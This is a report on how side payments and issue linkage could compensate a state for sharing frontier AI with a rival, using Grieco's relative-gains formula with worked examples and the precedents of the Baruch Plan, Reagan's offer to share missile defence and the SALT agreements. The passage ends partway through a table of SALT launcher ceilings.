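# Side payments and issue linkage in bargains to share AI with a rival state

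## How a payment can offset a relative loss

In international bargaining, a side payment is something of value that one party gives another to get it to accept a deal it would otherwise refuse. Issue linkage joins two or more issues in one bargain, so that a state that loses on one can make up the loss on another. Diplomats have long used both in trade talks, arms control and alliances. The question here is whether a rival could use them to compensate a state for sharing its most advanced AI systems.

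Suppose a state's companies have built a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its day, and a rival state asks for access that would benefit both. The state that gives access (the sharer) would collect fees and might gain a partner in preventing accidents, while the rival (the recipient) would get faster engineering, better medicine and a more productive economy. The recipient gains more because it starts further behind, so the sharer ends up richer than before but less far ahead. That lost ground is the sharer's relative loss. Between rivals, it can outweigh the gain, because the recipient may put its new strength into weapons or espionage, or drive a harder bargain next time.

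How much the sharer's relative position weakens depends a good deal on what it shares. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run it, retrain it, strip out its safeguards and copy it again, and no one can reliably take it back. The sharer keeps much more control with monitored access, where the model stays on its servers and the recipient sends requests and gets back answers. The sharer can keep logs, refuse certain kinds of work or cut the service off, though the recipient can still collect the answers and train its own model on them. Chips fall somewhere between. With enough of them, the recipient can train and run what it likes, and the sharer cannot easily take them back, but chips age, and a recipient that wants the next generation has to come back for it. Research results, such as a better training method or a technique for testing whether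 a model is safe, take almost no effort to pass on and are as irrevocable as weights. Their value depends on whether the recipient has the engineers and computing power to use them.

The recipient can compensate the sharer in several ways. It can make reciprocal concessions in the same field by sharing its own research or models, or by promising not to develop, train or deploy certain systems. It can grant inspection rights. It can accept a compute limit, a ceiling on the computing power it may own, rent or use. Or it can give way on something unrelated, such as a tariff, a mineral export or a territorial claim. A tariff cut makes the sharer better off and usually costs the recipient something. A compute limit works by reducing the recipient's gain, and may bring the sharer no direct benefit. Inspection rights mostly help the sharer verify that the recipient keeps its promises, so their value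 lies largely in making the rest of the payment believable.

### Grieco's formula

The sharer in this example would need no compensation if states judged a deal only by their own gains. Realists in international relations, who start from the absence of any authority above states, argue that states also compare their gains with their partners'. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, cites Kenneth Waltz's remark that an insecure state has to ask "Who will gain more?", because a partner that takes two-thirds of a joint gain may use the difference to damage or destroy it. Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists" because they fear a partner pulling ahead, though they need not seek superiority themselves.

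He put this into a formula for how a state values a deal:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the weight the state gives to the gap between them. If k is 0, the state cares only about its own gain. If k is 1, each unit by which the partner's gain exceeds the state's cancels one unit of the state's own gain.

A note in *Partners and rivals* (Tucker 1991) lists five conditions that Grieco said raise k: the partner is a long-term adversary rather than an ally; the issue is security rather than economics; the state's relative power has been falling; gains convert readily into further capability in the same field; and capability in that field carries over to others. Sharing AI with a rival appears to meet most of these conditions. It meets the fourth especially clearly, because AI can write software, including the software for building better AI. So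 k ought to be high, but the conditions don't give a value for it, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it.

The formula is also more permissive than the principle it was meant to express. Grieco's verbal rule was that a state declines to cooperate when it expects its partner to gain more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, compared the two using a state that expects 25 from a deal while its partner expects 60. The state refuses under the verbal rule because it would gain 35 less than its partner. It accepts under the formula with k at 0.7, because its score is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero. Lieshout considered this a defect in the formula, but it is more of an advantage for studying compensation, because it allows for a state that dislikes falling behind but will accept a deal if compensated enough.

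Political scientists disagree about how much relative gains matter in practice. Duncan Snidal modelled cooperation among many states and found that the effect of relative gains weakens as the number of states grows. Robert Powell attributed the concern to a state's circumstances rather than its preferences: a state that cares only about its own welfare will still mind a rival's gain if the rival could later use that gain against it. The three debated the issue in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal replied with a further proof that his result did not depend on them. Grieco found Powell's model constructive but incomplete, since it left out other reasons for being sensitive to gaps.

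Snidal's result is less relevant where only two states are competing for the lead, and more relevant if third countries could supply the recipient anyway. Powell's approach is more useful for a bargain over AI because it implies that k, the weight the sharer puts on the gap, need not be a fixed trait of the sharer. If the sharer worries about what the recipient could do with its gain, terms that restrict what the recipient can do (inspection, a ban on military use) may lower k, and with it the payment the sharer requires.

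### The range of acceptable payments

Grieco's formula describes how one state evaluates one deal. Testing whether a payment could make the deal acceptable requires applying the formula to both states at once. The derivation below is original to this report, and its numbers are illustrative.

Let sharing give the sharer a gain of a and the recipient a gain of b, both counted from a starting point where there is no deal and both score zero. The recipient then pays the sharer an amount t. The sharer ends with a + t and the recipient with b − t, so each unit paid closes the gap by two units: one leaves the recipient and one reaches the sharer. The sharer's score is

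(a + t) − k[(b − t) − (a + t)] = (1 + k)a − kb + (1 + 2k)t

and it accepts if that is at least zero, which means

t ≥ [kb − (1 + k)a] / (1 + 2k)

The recipient makes the same calculation from the other side, with the same k. Its score is (1 + k)b − ka − (1 + 2k)t, and so it will pay as long as

t ≤ [(1 + k)b − ka] / (1 + 2k)

The payments between these two values form the bargaining range, in which both sides are better off than with no deal. Its width is the difference between the two values, (a + b) / (1 + 2k).

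Now let a = 2, b = 10 and k = 0.5. Without a payment, the sharer scores 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −2 and refuses, although it would gain 2 in absolute terms. The smallest payment the sharer would accept is (5 − 3) / 2 = 1, and the largest the recipient would make is (15 − 1) / 2 = 7, so any payment from 1 to 7 is acceptable to both. The table shows how this range changes with k when a and b are fixed.

| Weight on the gap (k) | Sharer's score without payment | Least the sharer accepts | Most the recipient pays | Width of the range |
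|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | −6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | −38 | about 3.5 | about 4.5 | about 1.1 |
| without limit | – | 4 | 4 | 0 |

At k = 0 the sharer would pay up to 2 to share. As k grows, the range of acceptable payments narrows from both ends toward 4, which is half the difference between b and a.

People who ask for a deal that leaves the sharer's "net position unchanged" might mean either of two things. They might mean that the sharer is indifferent between the deal and no deal. With k = 0.5, this takes a payment of 1, after which the sharer has gained 3 and the recipient 9, so the sharer's own gain just makes up for the ground it has lost. Or they might mean that the gap between the two sides stays the same. This takes a payment of 4, after which each side has gained 6. A government that promises its legislature an unchanged gap but negotiates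 only for indifference will have to explain why it lost ground to its rival.

If both sides have the same k, the total to share out stays the same as the range narrows, because their two scores always add up to a + b, here 12, whatever the value of k. But a narrower range makes the deal more sensitive to disagreement about the recipient's gain. Suppose the sharer believes that the recipient will gain 14, while the recipient believes 10. At k = 0.5, the sharer's minimum rises from 1 to 2, still far below the 7 that the recipient would pay. At k = 5, the sharer's minimum rises to about 5.3 but the recipient will pay at most about 4.5, so no payment is acceptable to both. Estimates of what a frontier model is worth to a country could easily differ by more than these two do.

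The assumption of equal weights also makes a large difference. If the recipient cared only about its own growth, it would pay up to 10, and the range would run from 4 to 10 even if the sharer cared only about its lead (k at infinity). The range shrinks to a single payment only when both sides care about little except the gap.

Lieshout also criticized Grieco for ignoring the status quo. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will ally with a partner that gains far more from the alliance, because the alternative is worse. The derivation above assumes that both sides score zero without a deal. Suppose instead that the recipient, if refused, would build or buy something nearly as good and gain 6. No deal then scores 0 − 0.5 × 6 = −3 for the sharer, so the unpaid deal, at −2, is already the better choice. Much of the practical argument about compensation is about what would happen without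 a deal.

Tucker also concludes that the weaker party should pay the stronger when firms or states develop advanced technology together. Under his "compensation principle", the weaker partner has to adjust the terms or make a side payment to cover the stronger partner's loss of position. Unlike Grieco's formula, his model accounts for how far behind the weaker partner is. A partner with few capabilities brings the stronger side little benefit, and one that has nearly caught up threatens its position, so the stronger side does best with a partner a moderate distance behind. The more the stronger side minds losing position, the further behind that partner should be. Tucker tested this on two Franco-German aircraft projects, one with a moderate disparity between the partners and one with a small disparity. Two cases are thin support, and France and West Germany were allies. Still, the implication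 for AI is plausible: the rival most able to use shared technology and give something useful back may also be the one that would have to make the largest payment.

Any payment between 1 and 7 leaves both sides better off than no deal, but each side prefers a different end of the range, so they still have to bargain over the amount. Fearon (1998) pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that this dispute gets worse when the agreement is expected to last. A state that expects to be bound by the terms for decades has more reason to hold out for good ones, so the conditions that make an agreement easier to enforce can also make it slower to reach.

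### Paying in kind and paying with another issue

So far, each unit the recipient gave up has been worth a full unit to the sharer, but payments between rivals seldom work like that. Suppose each unit costs the recipient 1 but is worth only 0.2 to the sharer, because it comes in a form the sharer has little use for. With a, b and k as before, the sharer's minimum payment rises from 1 to 2.5. It rises less than fivefold because the sharer also values the recipient's loss in itself. The recipient's score at the minimum payment falls from 12 to 10.

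More generally, a payment that leaves the recipient worse off by c and the sharer better off by s raises the sharer's score by (1 + k)s + kc. A compute limit that does nothing for the sharer directly has s = 0. When k is 0.5, such a limit must leave the recipient worse off by 4 to win the sharer over, whereas a cash payment of 1 would be enough. When k is 5, the weights on s and c are 6 and 5, so a sharer this concerned with its lead values a loss to its rival almost as much as an equal gain for itself.

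A payment that may never arrive is worse than an unsuitable one. If the 0.2 is the probability that the recipient pays at all, the minimum promise rises to 5, because a missed payment neither benefits the state sharing its AI nor sets the recipient back.

By the same arithmetic, a concession on an unrelated issue can replace cash, and sometimes raises the sharer's score more. Suppose that by settling an old trade dispute, the recipient would lose 1 and the sharer would gain 3. The sharer's score would rise by 5, from −2 to 3, whereas a cash payment of 1 would raise it by only 2. States value most things differently, so each can give up what it values less in a package deal, which the two sides accept or refuse as a whole.

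Linking issues can make agreement possible when states cannot find an acceptable compromise on a single issue, because each side can yield on some issues and be compensated on the rest. The classic statements of this idea are Tollison and Willett (1979) and Sebenius (1983), and Urpelainen's *All or Nothing* (2009) credits them and Arthur Stein with it. Urpelainen treats a cash payment as the simplest form of linkage. He also finds that the option of linking issues cannot leave either state worse off in a two-state bargain, but that this does not always hold when more states join. Linkage also makes bargaining more work, because each added issue has to be negotiated.

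A relative loss is easier to offset when the recipient is strong on an issue where the sharer is weak. In *Bargaining with Linked Disagreement Points*, Leroux and Marrouch (2011) model two players bargaining over two issues, and define each player's strength on an issue as what it would keep if talks broke down. In the solution they propose, each player's total share depends on its combined strength across both issues, not on how that strength is split between them. A recipient that is weak in AI but very strong in minerals would therefore get about the same total share as the sharer. The solution is derived from stated principles of division and does not describe how governments actually divide things.

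Although Grieco was pessimistic, he collected examples of states paying to even out a bargain. Italy and Ireland received special subsidies for joining the European Monetary System. Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank that would support Norwegian industry, which helped to attract Norway to a proposed Nordic economic union. West Germany ran "offset" programmes to reduce what American forces in Europe cost the United States in foreign exchange. All of these examples involve allies or friendly neighbours, where k should be low and a broken promise is more inconvenient than dangerous. The evidence on whether linkage also works between adversaries comes from US–Soviet détente.

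### Bargains that a payment cannot rescue

A payment can make both states better off only if sharing produces a joint gain. If the sharer loses exactly what the recipient gains, then a = −b and the range of acceptable payments has zero width. The only payment both would accept is b, the recipient's entire gain, which leaves neither better off than without a deal. A contest purely for first place is like this, since two states cannot both be ahead. The case for compensation therefore depends on AI also being valuable for other reasons, or on a shared danger that the two states can reduce together.

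Trouble can arise even with a large joint gain if the thing at stake loses value when divided. Urpelainen calls this increasing returns and defines it by the condition λ·u(π) > u(λ·π), where π is a state's share of the gains, u is what the share is worth to it, and λ is a fraction between 0 and 1. A state would rather have a λ chance of the whole share than the fraction λ of it for certain. In his example, the whole asset is worth 1 to either side but half of it is worth only a quarter, so an equal split destroys half the value. Small islands have this property, and so do technical standards, because a blend of two designs may serve nobody.

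An advantage in AI could also be hard to divide, if a lead in capability speeds up the research that extends the lead. Half a lead might then be worth much less than half of a whole one, and a state that shared a model one generation old could give up most of what it values while giving the recipient little that it wants. Both sides would prefer to toss a coin for the whole lead, which gives each an expected value of one half, but nothing would make the loser accept the result. Issue linkage instead lets one side keep the whole lead and compensate the other on a different issue. Urpelainen reports that Fearon has used this possibility to argue that indivisible stakes do not explain why states go to war. The argument works only if the side that keeps the lead has enough to offer on other issues. If a lead in AI became worth more than everything else the two states could bargain over, no package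 could balance it.

The hardest obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. For example, the sharer might hand over the weights today in return for a promise to pay 4 in yearly instalments. Once the recipient has the weights, it scores 6 if it keeps paying and 14 if it stops. If it stops, the sharer drops back to −2 and cannot recover the weights. The sharer foresees this, so it refuses the deal.

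Fearon argued that the relative-gains problem is largely a subtler version of the commitment problem. On his account, uneven gains block a mutually beneficial deal only if the states cannot commit themselves not to use today's relative gains to extract more tomorrow, and also cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. He complained that Grieco and his allies had never explained when such a division would be impossible, since states could simply adopt one if it existed. He allowed one exception, which is that very risk-averse states, unsure how the gains will be distributed, might prefer no deal to every division on offer. The usual remedy for cheating is tit-for-tat, in which each side cooperates as long as the other does and retaliates when it stops. That can fail here because the shift in power may leave the injured side unable to retaliate effectively.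 A recipient might pay every instalment of the agreed price and still use its new strength to reopen the terms or press an unrelated claim.

The form of sharing therefore matters to the bargain. With monitored access, the sharer can stop service in the month that payments stop, so each side risks only a month's worth. A transfer of weights cannot be matched to payments in this way. The recipient would have to pay up front, and would then not know whether it had received the full model in working order. Monitored access preserves some of the sharer's leverage, but it does not remove Fearon's problem, because the recipient keeps whatever it has built or learned in the meantime.

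### Whether power decides the terms

*Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, by Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, takes a more optimistic view of payments than anything above. It starts from the Coase theorem in economics, which holds that parties who can bargain freely and pay each other will reach the efficient arrangement whoever holds the rights at the outset. In the model, one state offers another a policy together with a transfer of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If transfers are impossible, the policy depends on the second state's power, meaning how well it would do without a deal. If transfers are possible, the two states settle on the policy at which an extra unit benefits one side exactly as much as it harms the other, and power affects only the size of the transfer. Applied to AI, this would mean that two states agree on the amount of sharing that creates the most combined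 value, and that a strong rival gets the same access as a weak one at a better price.

Their example is a dispute over cotton. In 2008 the World Trade Organization ruled that American cotton subsidies broke trade rules and harmed Brazilian exporters. The United States kept the subsidies and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year.

The result is strong but depends on demanding assumptions. In the basic model, accepted offers always take effect, and neither state can default or run short of money. A ruling backed the cotton payments, but no court or trade body is set up to back instalments owed for model weights.

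Under weaker assumptions, Kennard and colleagues find that introducing payments can in some cases make a breakdown more likely, if one state does not know how well the other would do without a deal. They also consider a case in which power shifts between two periods and the rising state can pay only a limited amount. A small shift changes nothing, and the rising state can offset a moderate one by paying its counterpart. A larger shift requires a larger payment than it can make, so the two states can agree only on worse terms, and beyond a further threshold no peaceful agreement exists. In that model, the shift happens whatever the two states do. Sharing AI, however, would cause part of the shift, and the sharer can avoid that part by keeping its technology. Sharing may therefore stop well before the point at which the model predicts war.

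Ethan Kapstein's review of such payments, summarised in Princeton SPIA's *When Do Side Payments Between Countries Generate Positive Results*, comes closer to how governments seem to treat them. Because no agreement between states is truly binding, each side discounts what the other has promised, which lowers the joint value of cooperation. Promises can still have value, since even non-binding payments led to better outcomes in the laboratory, according to *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict*. Kapstein also found that the two sides are more likely to keep to the terms when the payment is a small political or economic burden. This helps ordinary bargains but is a problem for a sharer with a high k, which wants a payment partly because it burdens the state receiving the AI. The heavier that burden, the more reason the receiving state has to stop paying.

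## Two American offers to share strategic technology with the Soviet Union

A large side payment can also deter the recipient before bargaining starts. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place its atomic knowledge, and eventually its bombs, under an international authority that would include the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders thought the terms would leave their country exposed. In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan offered to share a defence against nuclear missiles for almost nothing in return, but the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him.

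### The offer of 1946 and its price

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the Soviet Union agreed in December at a meeting in Moscow. The agreement included a small package deal. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for Congress, the Americans wanted the commission to work in stages, each building confidence for the next. The Soviet Union accepted this mainly in return for close ties between the commission and the UN Security Council, where it had a veto. The stages and the veto then became two of the main obstacles in the negotiations.

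Dean Acheson of the State Department led a committee on the American position, advised by a board of consultants under David Lilienthal that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The two groups produced the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March 1946. Most of the steps needed to produce atomic power are also steps towards a bomb, so a country could keep a promise to use atomic energy peacefully for years and still be most of the way to a weapon. The consultants therefore doubted that inspectors could police national plants. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or run everything dangerous, from uranium supplies to production plants. If only the Authority could lawfully operate such a plant, any other plant that inspectors found would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

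President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said that once the system of control worked and the members had agreed on punishments, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, and the Authority would receive full information on how to produce atomic energy. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world and license research reactors and some power production to individual countries.

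In return, the Soviet Union and every other member would put their uranium and thorium under the Authority's control, admit its surveyors and inspectors, and accept international managers in any plant that could produce bomb material. The consultants had meant their plan to give other countries time to respond, since a government that seized one of the Authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months, and he added penalties that the treaty would fix in advance and no great power could veto. The ultimate penalty was war, so the Soviet Union would be giving up its power to block a UN-approved war against itself. Wu points out that the United States had earlier supported the veto in the UN Charter because it did not want American forces sent into action without its consent.

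In the section on the transition, which Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces, the consultants wrote that the American monopoly could not last and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. Sharing would only speed this up, though they could not say by how much. Theoretical knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or no time at all. So the relative loss that needed compensating was only the time by which sharing would shorten the monopoly, which was much less than the whole monopoly.

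### Who had to give up what, and when

The United States could not take back knowledge once it had disclosed it, so the consultants divided the disclosure into instalments. The members of the UN commission would get enough theory to understand the proposal. The Authority would get more once it existed, but the United States could withhold what it knew about weapons until the Authority began its own weapons research. Plants and bombs would stay where they were until the schedule required a transfer.

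The table lists the steps in order, though the consultants insisted only that control of raw materials come first and left most of the remaining schedule to negotiation. The condition for giving up the bombs comes from Baruch's speech.

| Step | What the United States gives | What the Soviet Union gives | Who has bombs if the plan collapses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks in the UN commission | Theory and description, with almost no know-how | Nothing yet | The United States |
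| The treaty takes effect and the Authority takes control of raw materials | What it knows about raw materials, and control of its own ore | Access to its territory, control of its ore, and its veto over punishment | The United States |
| The Authority takes over existing plants and builds others | Information on each activity as the Authority takes it over, and gradually the plants | Any dangerous plants it has built | The United States |
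| Control works fully | Bomb production, the stockpile and the remaining know-how | Little that it has not already given | Nobody |

The Soviet Union could hardly have built a bomb without control of its ore, so in practice it would have given up its weapons programme near the beginning, while the United States would have given up its weapons at the end.

Vannevar Bush, a member of Acheson's committee, wanted this order because the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. He argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Americans weaker. Acheson saw the early stages as a test of whether other countries would keep to the system. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out so that Americans could see where they would stand if someone double-crossed them. Lilienthal's consultants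 disliked the idea because they thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other nations into the plan. They gave in when the committee insisted, partly because someone else would otherwise have written the section. They could then assure readers that if the plan collapsed at any point in the transition, the United States would still be in a "favorable position" with regard to atomic weapons.

Baruch's proposal also gave no date for destroying the bombs, either in his speech or in the three American memoranda that followed. Under the majority's plan, the UN commission would decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. The Soviet Union could count on about one other vote on the twelve-member commission. It would therefore have opened its territory and then waited for a body dominated by its rivals to decide whether the Americans had to disarm.

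### Gromyko reverses the order

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days after Baruch's speech. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) first proposed a ban on making or using atomic weapons, with all existing ones destroyed within three months of the agreement. Each country would pass its own laws to punish violators. One committee would then work on the exchange of scientific information, and another on ways to make sure countries complied. The veto would stay as it was.

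The Soviet proposal was much less detailed than the American plan. Wu quotes the historian Joseph Nogee, who considered it a few principles with deliberately vague language about control rather than a plan. The Soviet Union later said that it would accept inspections at fixed intervals, but it refused to have inspectors permanently stationed in a country, and its proposals barely addressed hidden plants. It also acknowledged that nothing could guarantee a second agreement on control after the first had abolished the bombs.

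Gromyko was therefore asking the United States to destroy its bombs before inspection was agreed, while Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to admit surveyors before the United States gave up its bombs. Each country had a plausible fear of going first, because the bargain might break down halfway. If the United States had destroyed its bombs and the inspection talks had then failed, it would have faced a much larger Soviet army without its main weapon, and without knowing what Soviet physicists were doing. If the Soviet Union had admitted the surveyors and the Americans had then found a reason to stop, it would have faced the same bombs as before, and the United States would have known far more about where to drop them.

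When inspection can reveal targets, allowing it is a bigger concession than people often assume, even for an honest state with nothing to hide. The Soviet government could have expelled the inspectors, but it couldn't have made them forget the location of a uranium mine or a weak point in the railways. Wu mentions this as a possible explanation for the Soviet refusal: foreigners in positions of authority might have found strengths to attack and weaknesses to exploit. A state can't take back what inspectors have learned, just as it can't take back a technology it has shared. In 1946 the Soviet Union, as the weaker side, would have had to give up this information while the United States was still armed.

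In principle, the two governments could have traded in stages, with the United States dismantling some bombs for each region the Soviet Union opened to survey. But the early stages would have been worth little to Moscow, because the United States would have kept most of its advantage as long as it had a few bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Dismantling a bomb also left the nuclear fuel, which was the dangerous part. In 1947 the commission discussed a Soviet amendment calling for the destruction of all atomic weapons and could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

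### Concessions that neither side offered

If the trouble was the Soviet army and the American bomb, the obvious remedy was to bargain over both. Before the talks began, Baruch wanted to negotiate the disarmament of all weapons, but Secretary of State James Byrnes thought this a serious mistake and kept him to atomic energy. By the end of 1946, Gromyko had proposed a new commission on general disarmament. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* (1946), a press report from the time, describes the American position that such a study should cover only non-atomic arms. Both governments therefore had a reason to link the issues at some point that year, but neither did so on terms the other would accept.

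US recognition of Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence might have been another side payment. The historian Joseph Lieberman suggested that it could have softened Moscow's position on foreign inspectors. Wu reports this but says that nobody can prove or disprove it. Recognition would also have harmed mainly people in Poland and Hungary, and concessions on unrelated issues commonly harm third parties in this way.

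There may have been room to bargain over the veto as well. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bernhard Bechhoefer, another historian of the negotiations, thought the Americans should have asked which cases those were. Asking would have moved the argument from the Security Council veto to the powers of the control body, a much less sensitive subject. The United States held to its original position.

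The commission sent its first report, which largely followed the American proposals, to the Security Council on 31 December 1946. Ten members had approved it, and the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained. Truman told Baruch that the vote was a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. But the plan was useless without inspectors inside the Soviet Union, and the vote could not put them there. The Soviet Union vetoed the commission's reports in the Security Council in 1948. By the time the talks stopped in November 1949, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

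### Whether the offer of 1946 was sincere

Historians who doubt the American offer have some evidence. Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the episode says that Truman did not really support giving up the bombs and sharing the secrets. In July 1946 he wrote to Baruch that the United States should not throw away its "gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm. Wu found that American officials had given little thought to what the Soviet Union could accept. They worked on preventing and punishing violations, with the Soviet Union in mind. In an April 1946 telegram printed by the U.S. State Department (1946), American diplomats warned that Soviet delegates might learn more than Washington was willing to disclose.

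Bechhoefer gives a less cynical explanation for the missing timetable. By January 1947 the United States had demobilised so far that, he writes, Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the country "naked". This might explain why the Americans avoided details about when they would give up the bombs, but he does not openly question their sincerity. The consultants, at least, seem to have wanted the plan to succeed, because they warned that releasing information too cautiously could prevent the Authority from ever being established.

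The Soviet side may not have wanted a deal either. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's personal papers, mostly about the last three months of 1946. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, which publishes the collection, concludes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Wu had already suspected that they saw an advantage in delay because the Soviet bomb project was making progress.

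If so, a better sequence of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union expected to build its own bomb in a few years without letting foreign managers into its factories, whereas under the plan no country would have one. The American consultants had argued for sharing because the US monopoly would soon end, but that prospect also gave Stalin a reason to wait.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

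In March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Within a week he told reporters that a future president could offer the finished system to the Soviet Union, to show that neither country needed its missiles any longer. He made the offer to Gorbachev at Geneva in November 1985. According to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev did not find it credible and feared the system would allow the United States to strike first.

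Even an imperfect shield could cause that fear. Suppose the Soviet Union had 1,000 missiles and the United States had a shield that could stop 100. The shield would be almost useless against a full attack. But if an American first strike destroyed 900 missiles on the ground, the shield could stop the remaining 100, and the Soviet Union would be unable to retaliate.

SDI therefore threatened the Soviet Union with a relative loss. Reagan offered to share it as a side payment, to get Gorbachev to accept the development and eventual deployment of missile defences, together with deep cuts in missiles. In 1946, by contrast, the United States had asked for compensation in return for sharing.

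Reagan's offer gave Gorbachev little to rely on, because it would not have obliged the United States to share anything. Speaking at the United Nations in September 1986, Reagan proposed a treaty under which a country that wanted to deploy missile defences after 1991 would first have to offer a plan for sharing the benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. The two sides would have two years to negotiate. If they failed to agree, either could deploy after six months' notice.

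The two leaders met again at Reykjavik that October. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) contains records of the summit from both countries' archives. When Reagan repeated that he would share SDI, Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea seriously. He said that the United States would not even share oil-well equipment, computer-controlled machine tools or milking machines, and that sharing SDI would amount to a second American revolution.

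Gorbachev's answer was a good one, because export controls were the best evidence he had about American intentions. Since the late 1940s the United States and its allies had kept lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, and Reagan's own administration had blocked sales of oil and gas equipment in 1981 and 1982. An advanced missile shield would have needed the sensors, computers and software that those controls were meant to keep out of Soviet hands. The shield did not yet exist and would not be ready until after Reagan had left office, so a later president would have had to dismantle much of the export-control system to share it. Reagan could not guarantee that his successors would do so or that Congress would let them.

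Even a willing successor might have shared too little or too late. If the American shield had worked two years before the Soviet one, the Soviet Union would have spent those two years in the position Gorbachev feared. Soviet engineers could have tested the equipment they received, but they could not easily have told whether the Americans had kept a better version. The United States would also have had a motive to hold something back, because anyone who knows exactly how a shield works has a good idea of how to get through it.

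The summit broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI testing to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused. According to Klein, Reagan wrote in his diary that Gorbachev had wanted language that would kill the programme, and that "The price was high but I wouldn't sell." Gorbachev wrote that he could not agree to eliminate weapons on Earth while opening an arms race in space. By then the offer to share had little influence on the outcome. If Gorbachev had believed it, he would have had much less reason to insist on the laboratory limit.

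### How far either leader could be believed

The diary entry suggests that Reagan valued SDI for itself, not merely as something to trade away. The historian Paul Lettow similarly presents Reagan as a sincere opponent of nuclear weapons who saw missile defence as the way to get rid of them. Frances FitzGerald is more sceptical. She traces SDI largely to American domestic politics, especially pressure on Reagan from the nuclear freeze movement. Her account makes it easier to see the promise to share as a way of making the programme look harmless.

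The Americans distrusted the Soviets too. When Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons, the director of the American arms control agency called the proposal "largely propaganda" in a secret memo, since published by the National Security Archive. History News Network, reporting the release of the Reykjavik documents, says that such a deal would have required "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side had developed.

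Even if Reagan meant every word, Gorbachev still had to ask what another president would do with a finished system in the 1990s, which he could not predict from Reagan's character. This is the commitment problem with the roles reversed, since the state with the technology was the one that might later break its promise. Baruch had tried to deal with broken promises by giving an international authority control of the mines and plants and by fixing punishments that no great power could veto. These safeguards made the bargain easier to enforce but more dangerous for the Soviet Union to enter. Under Reagan's offer, the Soviet Union would have lost little by accepting the technology if it ever arrived, but letting SDI go ahead on the strength of the promise would have been dangerous.

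Gorbachev would have learned more from a small transfer than from a large promise. The United States could have started with goods he had named himself, selling first milking machines, which would have given the Soviet Union no military advantage, and then machine tools. He could then have seen whether American policy was really changing before he had to accept anything in space.

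## Missile limits, grain and trade in US–Soviet détente

Between Baruch's offer and Reagan's, the US and Soviet governments did complete several bargains over strategic weapons, between 1969 and 1975, during the easing of tension called détente. Some traded one kind of weapon against another, while others linked weapons to Berlin, Vietnam, grain or trade, with much more uneven results.

### Limits on defences in return for limits on missiles

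The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks SALT I SALT II*, Soviet negotiators wanted to limit only anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. The Americans insisted on at least beginning to limit offensive missiles. The United States had more advanced defensive technology but had stopped adding missile launchers, while the Soviet Union was still adding them. So each government wanted to restrain the programme in which the other was gaining. They broke the deadlock in May 1971 by agreeing to limit both ABM systems and offensive missiles.

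President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each country to defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Each country counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite instead of admitting foreign inspectors, so the Soviet Union did not have to accept the surveyors it had refused in 1946.

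The Interim Agreement banned new silos for land-based missiles but gave no figures for the missiles themselves. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts the existing numbers at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet. The protocol set ceilings for submarines, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
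|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Land-based and submarine launchers at the start | 1,710 | 2,358 |

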